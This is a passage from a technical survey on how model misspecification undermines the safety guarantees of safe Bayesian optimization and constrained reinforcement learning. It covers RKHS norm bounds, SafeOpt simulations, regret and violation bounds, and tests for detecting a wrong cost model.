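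A standard inequality, also used in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), shows how fast B can grow. If k(x, x) = 1, a function with norm B can change between x and x′ by at most B√(2 − 2k(x, x′)). Suppose a drug's toxicity rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between doses 0.30 and 0.31, and the length scale is 0.2. A function with norm 2 can rise by only 0.1 over that interval, so ε is at least 0.35. Reducing ε to 0.1 requires a B of at least 12, or at least 120 if the same rise takes place over a dose interval of 0.001.

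Every choice of B therefore has its own ε, which observations below dose 0.30 cannot reveal.

### What happens when B is wrong

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of had replaced the theoretical βₜ with a rule of thumb, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4. They used simulations to test this practice and the effect of a wrong B.

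The researchers generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10 for the squared exponential kernel. They gave SafeOpt the correct kernel and length scale, and a limit on steepness 10% above the measured value. For each function, they set the safety threshold so that part of the range was unsafe, then ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times with fresh noise. In the versions that used a value of B, they set δ = 0.01, which is meant to limit the failure rate to at most 1%.

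| Setting | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average over functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (true norm) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| B = 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |

On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with β = 2 were unsafe. With B = 2.5 the number was 1,338, and with the true norm it was zero. The result for β = 2 is unsurprising, because a norm of 10 requires a β of at least 10 even before the allowance for noise.

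The averages are much lower than the worst cases. For B = 2.5 the average is below the theorem's 1% bound, so a benchmark that reported only averages would make this setting look safe. But the theorem's bound applies to each function in the class, which matters to an engineer tuning one machine because that machine corresponds to a single function.

In a separate test, Fiedler and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 100 random observations and checked whether the band with β = 2 contained the whole true function. They repeated this on 10,000 data sets for each function. The band failed on an average of 2,727 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions, so the risk depends heavily on the function. These failures do not always cause safety violations, since the true function may leave the band on the harmless side or at an action the learner never considers.

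### Why a very large B is no remedy

Setting B very high guards against unsafe runs but often prevents exploration. In the table, no run was unsafe at B = 20, twice the true norm, but more than two thirds never started exploring. Even with the correct B, 30% of runs never started.

This follows from the formulas. After n observations of a single action, its standard deviation is √(λ/(n + λ)). With λ = 0.01 and B = 20, the B term alone adds 2 to the upper bound after one observation and still adds 0.45 after twenty. The starting action's neighbours stay uncertified unless its cost is below the threshold by more than the B term. In the earlier example without noise, a single observation lets the learner move 0.43 of a length scale with B = 1, but only 0.04 with B = 10.

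A designer also has no clear way to tell what counts as high. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into an upper bound. Some require exact values of the unknown function, and approximating these formulas numerically generally gives a lower bound, while safety requires an upper one. For many kernels, the norm is a weighted sum over frequencies that penalizes rapid oscillation. This helps intuition, but an engineer who knows that a motor responds smoothly still cannot say whether B should be 5 or 50.

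Many other kernel methods don't have this difficulty. A support vector machine, for example, can learn well without knowing the norm of the function it approximates. SafeOpt takes B as an input, and B has to be right from the first round because the safety requirement rules out a tuning phase. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) considers it harmless in most cases to assume that the function belongs to the space, but calls assuming a known limit on its norm "a severe limitation".

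Newer work has not removed the assumption. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a known B for the error in each component of its prior model, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* requires knowing the norm itself. Other researchers try to estimate the norm from samples, as in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026). Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, a variant whose safety depends only on limits on steepness and noise.

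### When the kernel or length scale is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt with the true norm but a length scale four times too long, using Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared exponential. They report safety violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the overall rate cannot exceed the worst function's rate, but both are far above 1%.

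The true norm offered no protection because it was the norm for a different kernel. For the Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter 3/2, changing the length scale leaves the function in the space but changes its norm. The kernel's Fourier transform implies that a length scale four times too long can multiply the norm by as much as 8. A designer therefore cannot choose B first and adjust the length scale afterwards.

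Using the wrong type of kernel hurt performance less in these simulations. When the researchers generated functions with a Matérn kernel and gave the learner a squared exponential kernel with the same length scale, performance hardly changed. They suspect that the length scale matters more than the type of kernel.

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) compares Gaussian processes with different kernels, trained on the same data from a simulated two-variable system. The part of the system unknown to the learner was a simple quadratic. The type of kernel greatly affected how often each model's 95% intervals contained the true value.

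| Kernel | Typical prediction error | True values inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (the correct form) | 0.00 | 100% |
| Squared exponential | 0.23 | 34% |
| Matérn 5/2 | 0.38 | 74.5% |
| Matérn 3/2 | 0.84 | 27% |

The squared exponential kernel's predictions were the most accurate after the correct kernel's, but its intervals missed the true value about two-thirds of the time. It also had a higher log-likelihood, the usual statistical measure of fit, than either Matérn kernel. A designer who chose between it and the Matérn kernels by accuracy or likelihood would have picked a model whose stated uncertainty was badly wrong.

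No single kernel was reliably conservative either. In a second simulation, of three connected water tanks, the Matérn 3/2 kernel covered at least 99.9% of the test points for every tank, while the squared exponential kernel covered only 54.3% for one tank.

These percentages measure interval coverage, not how often the controller behaved unsafely. The 95% intervals extend 1.96 standard deviations to each side, but Tonini and colleagues' safety rule uses a wider margin. In twelve rounds of safe exploration on the first system, their controller broke no constraint, although coverage was only 37% in the first three rounds. Tonini and colleagues still warn that underestimated variance can make safe sets too optimistic, and recommend checking coverage before relying on the intervals.

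Most applications of safe optimization still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review that covers 110 hardware studies. The review cites a 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues that traced safety violations to wrong kernel settings. Many engineers now fix these settings in advance instead of letting the algorithm adjust them, but according to Stenger and colleagues, it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

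### Widening the bound when ε is known

Suppose the designer does know a valid pair, B and ε. The true cost is then c(x) = f(x) + h(x), where f has norm at most B and |h(x)| ≤ ε everywhere. Bogunovic and Krause bound the effect of h much as in the linear case. It shifts the prediction by

kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹hₜ,

where hₜ lists the values of h at the tried actions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this shift to

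(σₜ(x)/√λ) · √( hₜᵀKₜ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹hₜ ).

The matrix Kₜ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ has no eigenvalue above 1, so the second factor is at most the length of hₜ, which is at most ε√t. Adding the ordinary bound and the new action's own ε, as before, gives

**|c(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ (βₜ + ε√t/√λ) σₜ(x) + ε.**

With a linear kernel, σₜ(x) equals √λ wₜ(x), and the extra term becomes the ε√t wₜ(x) of the linear case.

Their algorithm EC-GP-UCB plays the action with the highest upper bound on reward, using the widened interval. Up to constants and a dependence on δ, its regret is at most

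B√(γ_T T) + γ_T√T + εT√γ_T.

The *maximum information gain* γ_T is the most that T observations can reveal about the function, measured as the largest possible value of ½ ln det(I + K_T/λ). For a linear kernel with d features it is of order d log T, which gives the familiar ε√d T, and for the squared exponential it is of order (log T)^(d+1). For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν it grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithms, so the amplification factor √γ_T keeps rising. With two features and ν = 3/2, this factor is about four times larger after a million rounds than after a thousand. A richer kernel can therefore lower ε but amplify the remaining error more.

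In general, no algorithm can avoid regret of order εT over T rounds. Bogunovic and Krause consider a reward that is ε at a single action and zero everywhere else. A learner that chooses from a continuous range without knowing where the spike is will almost surely never find it, and so loses ε in every round. They also give an algorithm that achieves the same order of regret without knowing ε.

### What this means for safety

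The regret theorem does not cover safety violations. EC-GP-UCB chooses from all actions, safe or not, and the version for unknown ε by design plays the actions with the highest model uncertainty. Fiedler and colleagues reject these methods for safe optimization for this reason.

The widened bound still supports the same kind of safety test as in the linear case, in which the learner plays only actions for which

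μₜ(x) + (βₜ + ε√t/√λ) σₜ(x) + ε ≤ τ.

This is also an inference, because Bogunovic and Krause do not include a cost constraint. The test now requires a known safe action, ε, a valid kernel and a valid B.

The single-action spike shows why the final ε is necessary. If an action's smooth part f(x) is just below the threshold τ, its true cost may exceed τ by almost ε, and observations of other actions cannot rule this out. The learner must therefore give up actions for which f(x) is within ε of τ, although nearly all of them may be safe.

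*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, if the kernel is not expressive enough, its guarantee holds for the best approximation within the RKHS. For a cost constraint, this weaker guarantee would mean that the approximation satisfies f(x) ≤ τ, so the true cost c(x) could still reach τ + ε, where ε bounds the approximation error. Even this guarantee needs a wider confidence interval, because the learner's data come from c, not f.

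*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) reduces the amplification of ε by dividing the range of actions into regions and fitting a separate model in each, so that an error in one region does not distort predictions elsewhere. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is √(γ_T T) + εT, without the √γ_T multiplying εT. The result requires the kernel to satisfy extra conditions within each region.

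They also study learners that receive a fixed set of randomly drawn observations. In this setting, for some kernels on a one-dimensional range, the amplification of ε grows only logarithmically with the model's flexibility. This holds for periodic Matérn kernels, but not automatically for ordinary squared exponential and Matérn kernels on a bounded range.

Both results require data from the regions where predictions must be accurate. A safe learner at the edge of its certified set has no observations from outside that set, so a separate model there would have no data to fit.

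## Reinforcement learning: cost errors over many steps

An action in a constrained Markov decision process also affects later states, so a learner has to predict a sequence of events to judge it, and errors in these predictions can accumulate. For example, a robot that takes a corner too fast may slide for several seconds, whatever it does afterwards.

The process has states s, actions a, transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) and a one-step cost c(s, a) between 0 and 1. A policy π chooses an action in each state. Its *long-run cost* from state s is

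C^π(s) = expected value of c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + γ²c(s₂, a₂) + …, starting at s₀ = s.

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. At γ = 0.99 the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the long-run cost lies between 0 and 100. Some papers instead add up the costs over an episode of H steps without discounting, and H then replaces 1/(1 − γ). A policy is safe if its long-run cost from the starting state is at most τ. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* gives the example of a drone that may use a lot of energy for a moment but must not empty its battery. The constrained methods below require a benefit to stay above a minimum, and the descriptions here reverse the sign so that a cost must stay below a maximum.

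### Where the model can be wrong

**The one-step cost.** Suppose the learner knows the transitions, and its cost model is within ε of the truth everywhere. Its prediction Ĉ^π then satisfies

|C^π(s) − Ĉ^π(s)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, a one-step error of 0.01 becomes a long-run error of 1. That is still only 1% of the maximum, but a designer may set the threshold for serious harms far below the maximum. If the cost is the chance of a collision at each step, a model that predicts 0 instead of 0.01 misses about one expected collision per hundred steps.

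**The transitions.** Errors here can do more damage. Suppose the model's transition probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε_P in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. The cost still to come lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so a single wrong transition can shift its expected value by up to ε_P/(1 − γ). The same shift can occur at every step, which gives

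**|C^π(s) − Ĉ^π(s)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γε_P/(1 − γ)².**

For example, a machine might cost nothing while it works and 1 per step after it fails, with no possibility of repair. It fails with probability 0.001 at each step, but the model leaves out failures. At γ = 0.99, the true long-run cost is 9.0, while the model predicts 0. This error of 9.0 is close to the formula's upper bound of 9.9. An error of 0.001 in the one-step cost would change the prediction by at most 0.1.

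**The long-run cost function.** A learner can estimate long-run cost without adding up predicted steps by running a policy from various starting points, recording the total costs, and fitting a linear function to them. The relevant misspecification level, ω, is then the largest gap between a policy's true long-run cost, as a function of the state and first action, and the closest linear function.

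This gap can be much smaller than the error from adding up predicted steps. *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Vial, Parulekar and colleagues, 2021) states that if rewards and transitions are both within ε of linear, every policy's long-run reward is within Hε of a linear function. The same holds for cost, because the long-run cost equals the cost of the first step plus the true expected cost of the rest. Only the first step's errors count, and these are at most ε for its cost and (H − 1)ε for its transition. Adding up predicted steps gives an error of order H²ε.

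However, Li and Yang (2023) note in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* that fitting totals makes it hard to reuse data, because each new policy requires fresh runs. A safe learner would therefore have to run a policy before knowing whether it is safe. An accurate simulator avoids this problem.

### What the reward theorems guarantee

Most results on misspecified reinforcement learning bound lost reward and have no cost constraint, but they still show how quickly a small error can make a guarantee useless.

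*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studies *linear* Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. In the nearly linear version, each reward may differ from this form by up to ε, and each set of transition probabilities by up to ε in total variation distance. The algorithm works backwards from the last of the episode's H steps, fitting the expected future reward at each step by least squares and adding a bonus for uncertainty. Because the bonus after k episodes includes a term of order ε√(kd)H, much like the ε√t term in the bandit case, the learner must know ε.

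Over K episodes, or T = KH steps, their regret is of order

√(d³H³T) + εdHT.

The second term is εdH² per episode. With 10 features, 100 steps and ε = 0.001, it equals 100, the maximum reward in an episode. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing, although the model is wrong by only 0.001 at each step. Vial and colleagues reduce the term to ε√d H² with an algorithm that does not need ε as an input.

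Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, use a weaker assumption. A *Bellman backup* takes a guess at the value of each situation one step ahead and computes the value of the current step from it. The *inherent Bellman error* I is the largest error that can arise when the learner applies a backup to a linear guess and then approximates the result with another linear function:

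I = max over linear guesses Q of ( min over linear f of ( max over s, a of |f(s, a) − (backup of Q)(s, a)| ) ).

The quantity I is zero in every linear Markov decision process and in some nonlinear ones. A small I does not imply that every policy has a nearly linear long-run value, or vice versa. A designer who has checked only one of these assumptions therefore cannot rely on a theorem that uses the other.

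Zanette and colleagues obtain regret of order dH√K + √d HIK when every step has the same number of features d. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Their algorithm is hard to run because it must solve one large optimization problem over all the steps together.

It needs this joint optimization because the inherent Bellman error I only limits the error for linear guesses. Adding an uncertainty bonus separately in each state makes the guess nonlinear, and repeated backups can then multiply the error exponentially. This matters for safety because a cautious learner naturally adds a margin to its predicted cost in every state. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety* uses such margins, but it assumes exactly linear transitions, so backing up any function gives a linear function plus the cost. This suggests that a low inherent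 Bellman error would not be enough to justify its safety test.

The regret proof also allows events that a safety proof must rule out. Zanette and colleagues observe that a learner can make a very large prediction error in an unfamiliar situation, but that this "cannot happen for too long", because trying the action reveals its true value. If the error is about harm, trying the action may itself violate the safety requirement.

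Lattimore and colleagues extend their bandit method to a learner with a simulator that it can start from any state and action. The algorithm simulates the current policy from a small, well-chosen set of starting points and fits a linear function to the results. It then switches to the policy that looks best under that function and repeats the process. If every policy's long-run reward is within ω of linear, the final policy loses at most a constant times

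ω√d/(1 − γ)².

With d = 100, γ = 0.99 and ω = 0.001, the bound is 100 even if its constant is 1. That is the largest possible total reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. With the constants in Lattimore and colleagues' proof, this happens already at an ω of about 0.00004. They believe that the factor 1/(1 − γ)² cannot be improved.

That factor comes from repeatedly improving the policy. Estimating the long-run cost of one fixed policy is much easier. The bandit result then applies to long-run costs, so without sampling noise the same design gives an error of at most ω(1 + √(2d)), or 0.015 in this example.

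| Work | What must be nearly linear | Extra loss, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Each reward and transition, within ε | εdH² per episode |
| Vial and colleagues | Each reward and transition, within ε | ε√d H² per episode |
| Zanette and colleagues | Each backup of a linear guess, within I | √d HI per episode |
| Lattimore and colleagues | Every policy's long-run reward, within ω | ω√d/(1 − γ)² for the final policy |

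### When the error is small only on average

All four assumptions limit the error in every state, including states the learner will almost never visit. Li and Yang replace this with *locally bounded* misspecification, which averages the error over the states and actions that a policy actually visits. For any guess V about future reward, their model class must contain a function f with

average of |f(s, a) − (r(s, a) + expected V at the next state)|^p ≤ η^p for p = 1, 2, 3 and 4,

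where r is the one-step reward and η the permitted level of error. The same f must satisfy the condition under every policy. The class need not be linear, and their regret is of order √(d_E H³) ηK + √(d_E² H³K), where d_E measures the complexity of the class.

The model may now be completely wrong in some states. For p = 4, the condition allows an error of size 1 in a fraction η⁴ of the steps, which is one step in 10,000 at η = 0.1. Li and Yang do not consider costs, but a cost model could satisfy the same condition and still predict 0 at each of those steps when the true cost is 1. An operator who runs 1,000 episodes a day, each with 100 steps, would see about ten severe harms a day that the model did not predict.

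Whether this breaks a safety guarantee depends on the constraint. The missed harms add only 0.01 to the expected cost of an episode, so a limit on expected total cost could still hold with a small allowance, but the same harms would break a guarantee for every individual step. If the limit on total cost is very low, as it should be for a catastrophe, even an allowance of 0.01 may be too large.

The requirement that f satisfy the condition under *every* policy is strict. If a robot can deliberately drive into an area where the model is wrong, then under some policy it spends most of its time there, and the average error under that policy is large. The condition therefore tolerates errors in states that every policy reaches rarely, but not in states that a robot seeking reward can choose to visit.

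Li and Yang also give a method for unknown η. It tries the levels 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and stops when the estimated reward changes too much from one level to the next. By then the learner may have run a poor policy for many episodes. In their setting this only adds to regret, but a learner that must be safe could have caused harm in those episodes.

### Bounds on the violation itself

*Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs* (Tian, Yang and Szepesvári, 2024) is the only work discussed so far with a theorem that bounds constraint violation when the model of long-run cost is misspecified. The paper assumes that the long-run reward and long-run cost of every policy are each within ω of a linear function. The learner has a simulator that it can restart from any state it has already visited.

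Their algorithm puts a price λ on cost and repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the current policy's long-run reward and cost by least squares from simulated runs.
2. Shift the policy towards actions with a high estimated value of reward minus λ times cost.
3. Raise λ if the estimated cost is above the threshold, and lower it otherwise.

If the model understates cost, λ stays too low and the algorithm can settle on a policy that breaches the threshold. The theorem limits the breach. Let m be the margin by which the safest policy stays below the threshold, and α the accuracy the designer asks for. With high probability, the final long-run cost exceeds τ by at most

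a term of order √d ω/((1 − γ)²m), plus α.

The lost reward has the same bound. More simulation reduces α, but the term with ω remains. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that term is about 1 for d = 100, γ = 0.9, m = 1 and ω = 0.001, where long-run cost ranges from 0 to 10.

To remove the violation altogether, the algorithm aims for a stricter threshold, so that the error uses up the extra room. This works only if

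ω ≤ αm²(1 − γ)³/(1 + √d̃),

where d̃ is of order d up to logarithms. With the same numbers, d̃ = 100 and α = 0.1, ω must be below about 0.000009. The theorem also allows for a number of simulator queries of order d²/(α³m⁶(1 − γ)¹⁴), which is 10²¹ in this example. It is an existence result rather than a recipe for certifying a real system.

The guarantee applies only to the policy that the algorithm returns, so an algorithm that learns on a real machine could cause harm while it learns. The returned policy is also a mixture, which means the system picks one of many policies at random and follows it from then on. As with the expected-cost constraint for bandits, only the average has to meet the threshold, so many runs may follow a policy that breaches it.

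*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) assumes exact linearity, but one of its theorems shows how any bounded error affects the constraint. Let f bound both the error in estimating a policy's cost and the scaled shortfall of the method that optimizes the policy. The algorithm then exceeds the threshold by at most 6f. If f ≤ m/6, tightening the threshold by 4f avoids violations but can reduce reward by up to 16f/(m(1 − γ)).

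In the paper's setting, more data can make f as small as the designer likes. The theorem does not depend on where the error comes from, so f could also include model error, but it would have a minimum that more data cannot lower. The designer would have to know that minimum to set the threshold. The reward guarantee may also stop being useful well before the safety guarantee does. With γ = 0.9, m = 1 and f = 0.1, the algorithm avoids violations, but the permitted loss of reward is 16 when no policy can earn more than 10.

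If the model is exactly right, *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety* offers stronger protection during learning, keeping the expected cost of every episode below the threshold with high probability. Its algorithm runs a known safe policy whenever even the most cautious alternative fails the safety test, and the number of such episodes grows only logarithmically with K. The paper does not treat misspecification, but for a nearly linear problem its confidence bounds would presumably need an extra allowance, which by Jin and colleagues' calculation is of order εdH² per episode. If that allowance exceeds the safe policy's margin, the learner may never certify any other policy as safe.

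### Guarding against a chosen set of transitions

A simulator with the wrong transitions can make an unsafe policy look safe, however many runs the designer simulates. *Robust constrained reinforcement learning* addresses this by replacing the single transition model with a set 𝒫 of possible ones. A policy passes only if

max over P in 𝒫 of C^π_P(s₀) ≤ τ.

If the transitions from each state and action can vary independently within the set, the learner can compute this maximum with an ordinary backup that uses the worst transition at each step. The policy is then safe for every member of the set.

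The true transitions still have to be in the set. Suppose the safety threshold is 5. The machine that fails with probability 0.001 has a true long-run cost of 9.0, so it is unsafe. A designer who allows for failure probabilities up to 0.0005 calculates a worst case of 4.7 and approves the machine. Allowing for probabilities up to 0.002 gives a worst case of 16.5, so the designer correctly rejects it. But the wider set would also reject a machine with a failure probability of 0.0003, whose true cost is only 2.9. Robust methods replace the assumption that one model is right with the weaker assumption that the set includes the true model, but a larger set rules out more safe policies.

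### Models that are wrong in the safe direction

A model can also support a safety guarantee without being accurate, provided that it predicts outcomes at least as bad as the true ones. The exact condition compares a single step. Take the model's own forecast Ĉ^π as the cost of everything after the next step. The model's prediction for the current state must then be at least as high as the result of taking one *true* step and adding that forecast:

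**Ĉ^π(s) ≥ average over π's actions of [ c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) Ĉ^π(s′) ] for every state s.**

The proof is an inference from standard properties of backups. Write the right-hand side as BĈ^π, where B is the true backup for policy π. A higher forecast never lowers the result of a backup, so applying B to both sides again and again gives

Ĉ^π ≥ BĈ^π ≥ B²Ĉ^π ≥ …

Repeatedly applying the true backup converges to the true long-run cost C^π, so the predicted cost Ĉ^π is at least C^π. If the predicted cost is at most τ, the true cost is too.

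As in the bandit proof, only errors that understate harm threaten safety, and the size of the error plays no part in the argument. A model that gives the machine a failure probability of 0.01 is wrong by 0.009 and predicts a long-run cost of 49.7 instead of 9.0. This is far too cautious, but relying on the model never leads to approving an unsafe machine. The model that ignores failures is wrong by only 0.001, yet relying on it would lead to approving the machine at any threshold.

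If the condition fails by at most κ in any state, the same argument gives C^π ≤ Ĉ^π + κ/(1 − γ), so only the optimistic part of the error grows with the horizon. But at γ = 0.99, a κ of 0.01 can still add as much as 1 to the long-run cost.

The condition has to hold in every state that the policy can reach, so a designer cannot establish it by checking that the model is pessimistic on average. A model that overestimates most hazards but omits one can still violate it. The condition also has to hold for whichever policy the learner finally selects. The learner searches for high reward among policies with low predicted cost, so it tends to favour those whose harm the model underestimates.

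## Whether a learner can detect that its cost model is wrong

The safety tests in the previous sections need either an upper limit on the misspecification level ε or some assurance that the model errs only towards caution. A learner can get a lower limit on ε by comparing predicted costs with observed ones. If even the best linear fit misses the average cost of some tried action by 0.1, and noise cannot explain the gap, then ε is at least 0.1. But a good fit to the tried actions does not give the upper limit needed to certify a new action, because the new action's cost may lie far from the fitted function.

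Researchers designed most of the tests below to protect reward, so the claims about cost are inferences unless a source is named.

### Predicting one action from the others

Ghosh and colleagues propose a simple test of linearity. With d features, d suitable actions determine the weights, so any further action can serve as a check:

1. Play d + 1 actions k times each.
2. Fit the weights to the first d actions and compute a confidence interval for the last one.
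3. Compute a second interval for the last action from its own k observations.
4. If the intervals overlap, treat the problem as linear and use a linear bandit algorithm from then on. Otherwise, ignore the features and use UCB, a standard algorithm that learns about each action separately.

With this test, regret is of order d√T for linear problems and √(NT) for nonlinear problems that the test recognizes, where N is the number of actions. The chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially as the number of trials, k, grows, provided the errors are *non-sparse*. This means that if d + 1 actions are picked at random and the last is predicted from the others, the prediction is off by at least l with probability at least 1 − q, for some l > 0 and a small q. The required k grows roughly in proportion to 1/l².

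The test will usually miss a *sparse* error, one that affects only a few actions. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 actions and 20 features, every action deviates from linearity by more than 2. With 50 trials of each tested action, the test fails to detect the deviation in only 0.01% of runs. But if only one action deviated, it would be among the 21 tested actions only 2.1% of the time.

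They also ran the algorithm on ratings data from Yahoo, which they grouped into 500 actions with 50 features. A linear model's error in predicting an action's mean rating was 0.15 on average and 0.67 at worst. With 70 trials per tested action, or 3,570 rounds in all, the test correctly rejected linearity. With 10 trials per tested action, it accepted linearity, and the learner then had high regret.

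A safe learner faces two further difficulties. First, it must already know that all d + 1 test actions are safe, which rules out the test in the example with three doses. A straight line has two weights, so the test needs all three doses, but the learner knows only two safe ones, and a line can always be drawn through two points. The third is the full dose, which is unsafe. Second, a safe learner that rejects its model cannot safely fall back on UCB, because UCB learns about actions by trying them. It can only return to actions it knows to be safe on other grounds.

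### Comparing the model with a richer one

A more general test asks whether a more flexible model predicts new data better. Krishnamurthy and Athey (2021), in *Optimal Model Selection in Contextual Bandits with Many Classes via Offline Oracles*, consider a list of model classes of increasing complexity and assume that at least one contains the true function. To test a simple class, the learner splits its data in two. It uses one part to fit a model ĝ from the simple class, or from any class below it on the list, and a second model ĝ⁺ from the whole list. It then computes each model's average squared error on the held-out part. The simple class passes if

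**error(ĝ) ≤ error(ĝ⁺) + 4ξ + (26/3) · log(6/ζ)/n,**

where n is the number of held-out observations and ζ the permitted chance of a wrong verdict. The term ξ allows for the error of fitting a model to limited data. It grows with the complexity of the simple class and shrinks roughly in proportion to the amount of training data.

These allowances prevent false alarms but also hide real errors. With ζ = 0.01 and 1,000 held-out observations, the last term alone is 0.055. A model that is wrong by 0.2 on every action adds only 0.04 to the squared error, so it would usually pass. The last term stays above 0.04 until there are about 1,400 held-out observations.

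The test also measures error only on the actions the learner plays. Krishnamurthy and Athey show that the test needs on the order of d/b observations to detect a wrong class, where d is now the complexity of the simplest correct class and b is the average squared error over the actions played. Suppose the simple model is wrong by 0.2 on one action, which the learner plays in 1% of rounds. Then b is at most 0.0004, and with d = 10 the test needs around 25,000 observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the learner never plays the action, b is zero and the test cannot detect the error with any amount of data.

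Their algorithm avoids this by giving every action a positive probability in every round. They obtain better regret by also assuming *clear misspecification*, meaning that no way of choosing actions can make a wrong class look right. They consider this assumption reasonable for some real problems, but it rarely suits a safe learner, because keeping to cautious actions often makes a wrong cost model look right, as when a drug's toxicity jumps just above the doses tried so far.

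The comparison also depends on which classes are listed. If they all assume a smooth response, they can all miss the same jump, and their held-out errors will be similar.

### Dropping a model that breaks its promise

*Regret balancing* tests the learner's performance instead of its model's fit. Bogunovic and Krause use a version of it when the available actions change between rounds and ε is unknown. They run several copies of their algorithm EC-GP-UCB, each with a different guess at ε. For a million rounds and a maximum information gain of 10, their formula gives eight copies, with guesses that halve each time from 0.32 to 0.0025.

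Each copy comes with a promise, namely the regret bound that would hold if its guess were large enough. A master algorithm always runs the copy whose promised regret so far is smallest, which keeps the promises roughly equal. In per-round terms, it drops a copy when

average reward + promised regret per round + noise allowance < another copy's average reward − its noise allowance.

The left side is the most reward per round that the best policy could obtain if the copy's guarantee held. If another copy demonstrably obtains more, the guarantee is false. With high probability, this test never removes a copy whose guarantee holds, and the total regret has the same order as if the learner had known ε, apart from a term that grows with T only through the information gain.

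The master algorithm detects only that a copy of the learner has earned less reward than it should have, after the loss has occurred. It never determines whether the model is correct. The same scheme could monitor a safety guarantee, but it would detect that a guarantee of no violations had failed only after a violation.

### How many trials detection takes

Suppose the model predicts a cost of 0.4 for some action, the safety threshold is 0.5, and the true cost may instead be 0.6. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. The learner plays the action n times and checks whether the average observed cost is above or below 0.5. It reaches the wrong verdict only if noise shifts the average by at least 0.1 in the wrong direction, which has probability at most

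exp(−n × 0.1²/2).

This falls to 1% at n = 2 ln(100)/0.01, or about 920 trials. If the true cost is 0.6, every one of those trials violates the threshold, by a total of about 92.

The figure of 920 holds for any noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For exactly normal noise, about 540 trials are enough. A learner that stops as soon as the answer is clear can do better on average, but only up to a point. An inequality that Réda, Tirinzoni and Degenne (2021), in *Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification*, use for their own lower bounds implies that

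expected trials × 0.2²/2 ≥ 0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5,

so no method with both error rates at 1% can average fewer than about 225 trials.

The number of trials needed to detect an error in the cost model is proportional to the variance of the noise and inversely proportional to the square of the error. Detecting an error of 0.02 rather than 0.2 therefore takes 92,000 trials instead of 920. With a noise level of 0.1, as in the three-dose example, ten trials are enough to tell a cost of 0.6 from the predicted 0.4, but all ten patients would receive an unsafe dose.

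Ten is enough only if the prediction is free of noise. The linearity test estimates the cost at dose 1, minus five times the cost at 0.2, plus four times the cost at 0. This combination is zero for a straight line and 0.2 for the true costs. With equal numbers of patients at each dose, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 25 + 16 = 42 times that of a single average, so the test needs about 390 patients per dose. The learner can give fewer full doses if it first collects far more data at the two safe doses, but it cannot avoid full doses entirely.

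A learner that monitors its model continuously must also allow for repeated checks. If it runs an ordinary 1% test after every round, it will eventually raise a false alarm even when the model is right. Krishnamurthy and Athey, who test after each of a series of ever longer periods, divide the permitted failure probability among the tests. An *anytime-valid* test instead uses a bound that holds in all rounds at once. The noise theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári provides one. If the prediction for an action is exactly right and the noise level is 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average of the first n observed errors stays below

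√( (n + 1)(2 log(1/δ) + log(n + 1)) ) / n

in absolute value for every n. The learner can check this after each trial and reject the model the first time it fails.

With δ = 0.01 and a true error of 0.2, the bound falls below 0.2 after about 380 trials, so in a typical run the learner has detected the error by then. With normal noise, about 1,010 trials are enough to detect it in 99% of runs. Réda and colleagues mention an earlier sequential test by Chatterji, Muthukumar and Bartlett, which lets a learner switch between a linear and an unstructured model while it runs. Such tests shorten the period of harm, but none can detect an error before the first observation of the action.

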